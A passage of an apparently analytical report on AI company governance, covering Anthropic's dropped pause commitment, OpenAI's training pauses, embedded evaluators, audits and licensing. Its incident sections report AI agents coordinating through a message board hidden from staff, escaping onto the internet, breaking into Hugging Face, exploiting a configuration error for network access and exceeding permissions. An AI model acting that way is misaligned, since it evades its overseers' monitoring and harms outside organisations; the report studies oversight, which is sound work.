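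Some protections don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If Halden had adopted this policy, it would still have needed such safeguards after a rival's launch on 1 June.

The new policy also strengthens some of the four conditions of control. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show most staff the unredacted version. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The previous policy only required the company to tell them its decision before acting on it. In April, Anthropic (2026) let the Trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of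 reviewers. Although the company has promised less about stopping, it has given more people the information and standing to object.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is a version of the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

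In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **Thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
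- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act.
- **One company might not be able to meet the highest standards.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that defending a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

These arguments don't all support dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic says it handled ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards, as the old policy required. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade others, but it didn't stop Anthropic from keeping its own promise. Similarly, a company that can't build the safeguards it has promised can still keep a promise to pause, though doing so would be very expensive.

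The case for the rewrite therefore depends mostly on competition, and on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than paused. That may be true, but any company can believe it about itself. Suppose Halden and its rival both adopt Anthropic's competitor clauses, are a month apart, and know little about each other's safeguards. Neither has a significant lead or strong evidence about the other, so neither has to delay, even if both would willingly delay together. If each could prove that its precautions were strong, both would have to match the better of the two. Anthropic says these commitments can help only if other developers also invest in demonstrating their safety.

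Anthropic's own account includes evidence that the old rule worked. The company says that having to comply with it led staff to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, at reasonable cost. Anthropic has reason to speak well of its own policy, but this is also an argument for keeping binding requirements. The new safety roadmap instead consists of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

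A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The May 2025 clause about less careful rivals had already weakened the pause promise, but it was in a footnote, and few people who had heard of the promise would have known about it.

Anthropic could have kept the promise but made it meaningless by defining the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to comply with. It says it considered this and decided it would undermine the policy's intent. Deleting the promise openly was better than symbolic compliance, because outsiders at least know they can no longer rely on it.

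### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments. Its reviewers said the changes, which they called "moving goalposts", had undermined safety frameworks across the board.

OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions make the clause harder to use as a general excuse, and the public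 would learn that OpenAI had used it, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

OpenAI still has a written rule that can slow development. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level, above "High", needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The rule doesn't mention a pause, but if OpenAI lacked the safeguards, it would have to stop at least some of the work to comply.

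Meta promises to halt only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This has a similar effect to Anthropic's clauses, because once a rival's model can enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model no longer meets that condition. The case against Google DeepMind is harder to assess, because the institute's summary of the index doesn't identify the wording the reviewers objected to. The loosened threshold that Stelling and colleagues noticed didn't refer to competitors. But according to Semafor, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

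### The July break-in as a test of governance

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI says this happened while it was testing several models' hacking abilities, and that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

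For governance, the most important failure was that employees lacked information about what the agents were doing. Staff said the agents had worked together for months before the attack and left notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run or test in which models used tools.

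A committee with an absolute veto couldn't have stopped activity that nobody had noticed. The break-in also happened well before the stage where most frameworks apply their strictest checks. Halden's committee reviews a model before it goes on sale, but OpenAI's agents caused harm during a safety test, before anyone had to decide on a release.

OpenAI acted quickly once it discovered the problem, shutting down a service that its training depended on on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work piece by piece.

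### OpenAI's August pauses

On 7 August, after tests of an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached this conclusion the night before, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

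OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures. Other research and customer products continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

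The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company released the model on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI had set the new security requirements, decided that it met them and ended the pause.

The written framework probably contributed to the pause of 7 August, since OpenAI had tied safeguards during development to the Critical level before it tested Astra. The two-week training pause is harder to attribute to the framework. OpenAI described Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as separate developments that both made stronger safeguards urgent, and Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI presented the training pause as carrying out a general commitment to slow or stop work on systems it couldn't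 adequately safeguard. Under that commitment, the company could decide when to pause and for how long.

The company also didn't say in these announcements who ordered the pauses. The Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee might have pushed for a pause, or the chief executive might have wanted one from the start.

A new OpenAI procedure could give staff more control over future incidents. If the company's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This means staff should stop the activity if they are still unsure, which is the reverse of what the intern in Ali and colleagues' study experienced. It isn't clear what happens if a senior manager objects.

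### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it had contained the incident, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but didn't announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. They found ways out, including previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit.

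The main condition of the restart was that OpenAI's most advanced models would train without access to the live internet. They practise instead on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The restriction is substantial, but OpenAI chose it and could presumably remove it.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The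 public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fixes had been made.

The September incident casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement in August, when it described new controls meant to prevent a single failure from giving a model unauthorised internet access. But the company caught the problem and paused again, which it might not have done if the August pause had been purely for show.

### A shelved release and Anthropic's pause

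In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. If the report is right, this is some of the better evidence that safety tests can stop a launch. The report doesn't establish whether a written rule required the decision or whether anyone at OpenAI opposed it.

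Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The delay promises in its February policy concern highly capable models and the position of competitors, so they didn't clearly require this pause, but Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

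| What stopped | Trigger | Did a written rule require it? | Length | Outside check before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of models meant for release | Mainly the July break-in | Only a general promise to slow or stop | Two weeks | None announced |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Test results | Partly, through the rule on Critical models | Varied by project | None announced |
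| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | The September escape | Arguably, for models at the Critical level | 11 days | Evaluators hadn't verified the fixes |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Unclear | No end date known | Not applicable so far |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training and outside hacking tests | Apparently break-ins during tests | Not clearly | Several weeks for the training | Unclear |

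### Ability to stop and obligation to stop

The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run while its rivals were free to continue, even though leading models rarely keep their lead for long. Two companies have slowed down alone, so companies that say they can't should have to explain those cases.

Conditions were relatively favourable for a pause, though. OpenAI's agents had compromised both its research systems and another company's, so tighter security was in its commercial interest. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or government intervention. In the cost-of-delay calculation, these risks raise the expected cost of carrying on. OpenAI also kept selling its existing products during the pause. A company would find it much harder to stop for months over a danger that mainly threatened other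 people and that no incident had made public.

The announcements don't show whether rules influenced the decisions to pause. If OpenAI's leaders all wanted to pause, they would have done so even without a safety framework. But the Safety Advisory Group may have argued for a pause and won because it could cite the rule on Critical models. Only a disagreement would show whether anyone had effective control, and none over these pauses has become public.

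Anthropic had dropped its main pause commitment by August, while OpenAI still had a rule requiring safeguards during development. Yet both companies paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. This weakly suggests that the incidents mattered more than the written rules, but two companies are too few to show it, and the pauses differed in scope.

Relying on incidents to trigger pauses is risky even if companies respond well to them. Halden's testers broke its safeguards before anyone outside was harmed, but a company that stops only after an incident would still launch the model. It would then learn from the first serious misuse, which could be far too late if it involved a biological weapon. OpenAI's pause of Astra work and the reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are more encouraging because test results prompted both.

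On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, after two weeks of intensive talks, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted partners. DW reported that the government lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June.

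Anthropic couldn't end this stop by deciding that its own safeguards were good enough, which made the order much closer to effective control than anything in the companies' announcements. But the order was abrupt and rested on national security concerns, and neither Anthropic's safety framework nor a published danger threshold determined when it would end. The government had the authority that internal reviewers often lack but, like the companies, acted largely at its own discretion.

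## Proposals for stronger overseers inside and beside the company

Nobody at Anthropic could overrule the government's order of 12 June. Some reformers want overseers who could resist managers in a similar way but who work inside or beside the company, where they would see more and could act sooner than a government. The main proposals are a safety officer with a veto, an independent board, outside compliance reviewers, and evaluators who work in the company's offices.

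### A veto and time to use it

After comparing four companies, Frimpong proposes review bodies that can delay a release, a formal route for unresolved concerns, and a clearer separation between safety oversight and commercial incentives. He also proposes "temporal governance", meaning rules that protect time for review, such as minimum testing periods and checkpoints at each stage of a release. He doesn't specify who should have the power to delay a release or how long a review should last.

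Halden could fill in the details like this:

1. The board appoints a safety officer, who reports to the board and not to the head of product.
2. Testers send her their full results at the same time as they send them to the managers.
3. When she confirms that the evidence is complete, a 28-day review begins, and managers can't shorten it.
4. If she refuses the release, it stays blocked unless the board overrules her in writing.

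The testers reported on 25 May, so Halden could launch on 22 June at the earliest, three weeks late. The delay would cost about $173 million on the earlier assumptions. Later reviews should cost less, because managers who expect them can finish testing sooner and prepare the launch while the review runs.

When the review period starts matters at least as much as how long it lasts. If the 28 days began when managers submitted the model, they could hand over the most worrying results on day 27. The officer also needs both the review period and the veto. If she had only a veto, she would have to block a release just to get time to read the evidence, which would use up goodwill she may need later. If she had only a review period, the chief executive could wait until 22 June and launch regardless of what she had found.

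The veto achieves little if the chief executive can dismiss its holder on 26 May and appoint someone more agreeable. Halden could give her a fixed term, let only the board remove her, and keep her pay independent of launches and the share price. It could also keep a refusal in force until her successor has reviewed the same evidence for the full 28 days. This last rule is probably the most useful, because dismissing her would then delay the launch.

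That protects the officer from the managers but not from the board, and shareholders can usually replace the board. OpenAI's structure partly addresses this, because the company's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has scrutinised the restructuring, calls this duty the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general secured. Directors with such a duty couldn't openly justify removing a safety officer by citing lost sales. They could still say she had misjudged the risk, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

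Frimpong didn't test any of these proposals, and he had no company with a working veto for comparison. The interviews with responsible AI staff support his account of weak authority and rushed reviews, but they provide much less evidence that the proposals would fix these problems.

By Frimpong's own governance inversion hypothesis, the safety officer he proposes could become one more layer that slows everyone down. That risk depends on what Halden does with its existing legal, security and ethics reviews. Authority becomes more concentrated if the officer can stop a release alone and the other reviewers only advise her, but stopping a release becomes harder if she needs their agreement.

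A veto holder may also refuse too often, since people will blame her for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. The appeal to the board is meant to correct this. It works better if both sides have to give written reasons, because a board that overrules a specific finding takes some responsibility for what happens next.

### A board with binding decisions

An officer on Halden's payroll will never be fully independent of it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose a separate body modelled on Meta's Oversight Board, where they both serve. Meta launched the board in 2019, after several crises, to review the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms.

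Proponents of stronger overseers think effective oversight has three requirements. First, the overseer must be independent, which means it makes some decisions that bind the company, chooses its own members, and has money the company can't take back. Second, it needs standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. These could be rules the company has committed itself to in advance, or an external source such as international human rights law, which Meta's Oversight Board uses. Third, the overseer must publish its reasons, and the company must reply publicly even to advice it may reject. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. Proponents complain that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, serve one-year terms under an agreement that isn't public.

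At Halden, such a body would receive the test results before the launch, decide whether releasing the model would break the agreed standards, and publish its reasoning with any dangerous details removed. Its members would have no stake in the launch, and Halden couldn't replace them. On paper, this proposal combines authority and independence better than the others. The body's access to information would depend on what Halden had to hand over, and its time to review that information would depend on whether the launch had to wait for the ruling.

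According to Yoshino and Lemos, the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That record deserves some respect, since few companies have let outsiders overrule them. But the figure includes partial adoption, and it gives an easy change to a help page the same weight as an expensive change to a product. Yoshino and Lemos are also judging their own institution, although they admit that it is "far from perfect".

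The Board's narrow binding power is a more serious limitation. Meta must restore or remove a post when the Board tells it to, but the Board's broader recommendations are only advice. An AI company could copy this division by letting a board rule on individual chatbot answers while leaving releases to the chief executive. The board could then build an impressive record without ruling on the decisions that create the most risk.

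Restoring a post also costs Meta almost nothing, whereas eight weeks of delay would cost Halden about $460 million. Even if a company obeyed all of 200 cheap decisions, that would be weak evidence that it would obey one very expensive one. Most mistakes about posts are also reversible, so a board can still be useful when it rules after a post has gone up. If it rules on an open-weight model after release, it can't get the copies back.

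Choosing standards is also difficult. Halden can't change human rights law, but that law doesn't settle whether three successful attacks in forty are too many. The board would need technical thresholds for that, and the obvious source is Halden's safety framework, which Halden can rewrite. One solution would be to apply any loosening of the framework only to models whose training starts afterwards, so that managers couldn't change the rules for a model that was about to fail.

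Companies may object that a board of outsiders would be slow, ignorant of the technology and accountable to nobody. Ben & Jerry's lends some support to the last objection, because its independent directors badly misjudged how much power they had. Yoshino and Lemos respond by proposing a defined remit and published reasons, which let critics attack a bad decision on its merits. That helps with accountability more than with speed or expertise. A small permanent staff of testers would help with those, but would make the board more expensive.

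### Reviews of whether a company follows its rules

A third-party compliance review is a more modest proposal, since the reviewer reports on what the company did but makes no decisions. Homewood and colleagues worked out the practical details, including who should do the review, and rated six kinds of firm. The four giant accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rated well on risk management, compliance work, reputation and confidentiality, but poorly on knowledge of AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had nearly the opposite profile, with excellent knowledge of AI and no experience of compliance reviews. The paper therefore suggests pairing the two for a more ambitious review. Its recommendation is not entirely disinterested, since METR is one of the contributors' institutions.

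The reviewer could see four kinds of evidence, and they would reveal very different things about Halden:

- **Structural:** organisation charts and board minutes would show that Halden has a safety committee.
- **Procedural:** internal reports and approval emails would show whether the committee signed anything before the launch.
- **Operational:** staff interviews and message threads might reveal that the chief executive had overruled it.
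- **Technical:** test results and system logs would show the three successful attacks.

A company that wants a cheap review can stop at the first kind, and it would then get a favourable report on a committee that had no effective control.

The reviewer then has to turn vague promises into specific things to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest listing concrete "controls" for each promise. For instance, a company might promise that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release. The reviewer could check whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether the company reassesses the threats every quarter. These checks make a breach much easier to spot. But Halden could pass all of them with two monitors who never object to anything, which is the danger Power saw in auditing.

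Publication can range from nothing to a detailed report with planned corrections. In a middle option, the public learns the overall result while governments and large customers get a summary. The paper mentions a precedent from nuclear power, where plants can disclose that their peers have reviewed them but the findings stay confidential. Confidentiality encourages candour but gives outsiders little reason to trust the plant more.

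Even the paper's "comprehensive" package delays releases only until the company complies in certain key areas. The company would choose those areas in advance and could decide which of the reviewer's findings it agreed with. Under every package, a reviewer has only the authority the company gives it.

A third-party review brings expense and security risks, though a large developer can probably bear both. Besides fees, a review takes up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, and much of this expense is the same for small companies as for large ones. Reviewers may also see information that would help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but that count can't be converted into a probability without knowing how many third parties had access in those years. They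 suggest vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, and showing them the most sensitive documents only in supervised rooms. Banks and cloud companies already manage such reviews, and a good reviewer may also find existing security holes.

Staff silence may be harder to fix. Employees may fear retaliation, or worry that a documented problem could later prove negligence in court. Many also own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and anonymous reporting. These would work reasonably well in a department of 300 people, but if only five people sat on Halden's committee, the chief executive could probably guess who had talked.

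The more ambitious packages call for a review every 12 months. If Halden makes ten releases a year, most of them will be months old when the reviewer arrives. Reviews before major releases would be more useful. People behave better when they expect an inspection, which is usually a weakness of inspections, but this timing would encourage Halden to be most careful just before a dangerous model goes on sale. Companies will probably resist it because a bad finding could delay the launch, which is also why it would work.

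### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

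Anthropic announced its main arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

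Other evaluators get less access or less freedom to publish than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also planning a middle tier of evaluators who could publish without approval but would see less than METR does. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have given up much of that control, at least for METR.

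These terms give METR good access and fairly good independence, but no authority to stop a release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but METR can only tell people what it found, whereas a bank inspector works for a regulator that can punish the bank.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison on other grounds. He told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their effort keeping up with the documents. He has a point, but the choice of what to examine may matter more than the size of the team. Suppose Halden logs 1,000 incidents in a quarter, five of them serious, and its evaluators have time to study 100. If they choose at random, their chance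 of finding at least one serious incident is about 41%. With three times the staff, they could study 300, and the chance would rise to about 83%. If Halden chooses the incidents, the chance could be zero with a team of either size.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The details vary a lot, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows by quoting the terms:

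- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for models that act against their developers' intentions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
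- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics said that assessors weren't getting the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

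The critics are right that the terms fall short of the promise, but the projects could still be valuable. An expert who spends four months checking whether a model would deceive its developers can learn something important without reading everyone's messages. However, thezvi notes a more basic omission, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Evaluators could therefore do excellent work on the models without learning whether anyone can stop a release.

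Under Apollo's publication rules, for example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee at Halden told an assessor under these rules that the chief executive had overruled the safety committee. If Halden declined to confirm this and no document proved it, the assessor could report that Halden had declined, but not what the employee had said. Some such rule is reasonable because office gossip is often wrong, but it lets the company largely decide whether the most direct evidence about control can be published.

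Employees may still not talk to outside assessors. Before the agreements, OpenAI had fired three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, staff who suspect that talking to an assessor could end their career will probably say little.

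### What evaluators have found, and who pays them

There is some direct evidence that this kind of access uncovers problems. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's own staff had presumably had longer to look for them.

A lack of time or access limited two other reviews. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a method that defeated the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's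 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. An embedded evaluator would have this problem too, even with more time. But some of the evaluator's most useful questions are about the past, such as whether staff ignored a warning or skipped a test, and answering those doesn't require predicting how a model will behave.

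Payment can compromise an evaluator's independence. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they measure a model's use, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks worse. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluations led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has gone as far as the Gujarat reform, which stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

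Refusing payment doesn't make METR fully independent, because it can't do its work without the companies' cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. To its credit, METR disclosed these conditions, but an evaluator that wants access again still has some reason to soften its criticism.

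### What the company can still take back

| Proposal | Authority to stop | Independence | Access | Time | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer with a veto and protected review period | Yes, unless the board overrules her | Partial, since the company employs her | Good, if testers report to her directly | Good | Whether to keep the rule |
| Independent board with binding decisions | Yes, within its remit | Strong, if it has its own funds and picks its members | Depends on what the company must hand over | Good only if launches wait for rulings | The remit |
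| Annual compliance review | No | Partial, since the company picks and pays the reviewer | From organisation charts to raw logs | Poor, since most releases fall between reviews | Scope, publication and response |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Fairly strong, since it takes no payment and can publish without approval | Close to an employee's | Limited by a team of six | Choice of evaluator, narrow redactions, and all decisions |
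| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Varies | Selected models, records and staff | Weeks or months | Scope, many of the interviews, and all decisions |

Two of the companies have begun to carry out only the proposals in which outsiders look and report. This is unsurprising, because a company gives up much less by letting METR criticise a release than by letting METR block it. But outside evaluators could work well with an internal safety officer who has the authority to refuse a release. On 25 May, Halden's evaluators could take the raw results straight to the safety officer, who could use the 28 days to question the testers and then refuse the release. This would make it much harder for managers to hide the facts from her.

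Halden must still consent to all of this at the start, and afterwards the safeguards depend on how easily it can withdraw that consent. A four-month pilot ends unless the company renews it. The company's board could remove a veto set out in an internal policy at a single meeting. Irrevocable funding would keep an independent board in existence, but Halden could still ignore it unless its powers were in a contract or charter that someone else could enforce. OpenAI's safety committee is harder to get rid of than most such bodies because attorneys general made its powers a condition of the company's restructuring.

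A competitor that refused all these arrangements could launch first and take some of Halden's customers, which would give Halden a reason to reconsider its own. Amodei had asked for stronger measures in June, three months before his pledge. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks.

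## Proposals for authority held by governments, licensed regulators, deployers or competitors jointly

Halden could turn away an embedded evaluator, but its board could not withdraw the powers of the agency that Amodei asked for in June, because those powers would come from a statute. Halden's American rivals would have to obey the agency too. Other proposals would give authority to licensed private regulators, to the organisations that use AI, or to the developers acting together.

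### Licences and inspectors

A licensing law would keep a model off the market until an agency approved it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, Halden determines for itself that a model's risks are acceptable and puts it on sale, and the Commission has to act if it disagrees, so unclear evidence works in Halden's favour. If Halden needed a licence, it could not launch on 1 June while the agency still had doubts about the three successful attacks in forty. Each week of delay would cost Halden about $58 million on the earlier assumptions, which would give it a strong reason to produce clear evidence quickly.

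A licence to sell doesn't cover what happens before the sale, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A government could also require a licence before any training run above a certain amount of computing power. But the agency would have to decide before the model existed, without any test results. It could judge Halden's security, monitoring and shutdown plans, but Halden could do well on all of these and still train a dangerous model.

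Inspectors could cover the period between the two licences. A government inspector based at Halden would see roughly what METR's team sees at Anthropic, but could also order Halden to stop a training run. Halden would have to obey first and appeal afterwards. The American government's order to Anthropic in June had this kind of force. To limit the damage from an inspector's mistake, a law could make each order expire after two weeks unless a more senior official renewed it.

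The Commission's powers, in force since August 2026, are closer to inspection than to licensing, because nobody needs its permission to launch. The AI Office's preference for compliance dialogues will make its record hard to judge. A company might add a safeguard after a private conversation, without a fine or public order, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the office had asked for it. A list of the changes that companies made after the AI Office raised a concern would therefore be a much better measure of European enforcement than a count of fines.

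### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois chose a milder form of public authority. In July 2026 it became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law, SB 315, goes further than the other two by requiring these developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to LegiScan's summary, the bill also sets rules on the auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results (*IL SB0315*, 2026).

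Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This improves on SB 53, under which outsiders mostly have to trust Halden's account of what it did. But according to the law firm Akerman, the auditors will check whether developers follow their own protocols. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review, not an adequacy review. If Halden's framework says only that safeguards must "withstand" attack, an auditor would struggle to fail Halden because three of forty attacks succeeded.

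The audits may also strengthen the incentive SB 53 created to write vague frameworks, because they make a breach more likely to be discovered.

The Illinois law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These measures could matter as much as the audits, because an employee can report that a committee was overruled in the week it happens, while an annual auditor might arrive ten months later.

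### Expertise, speed and capture

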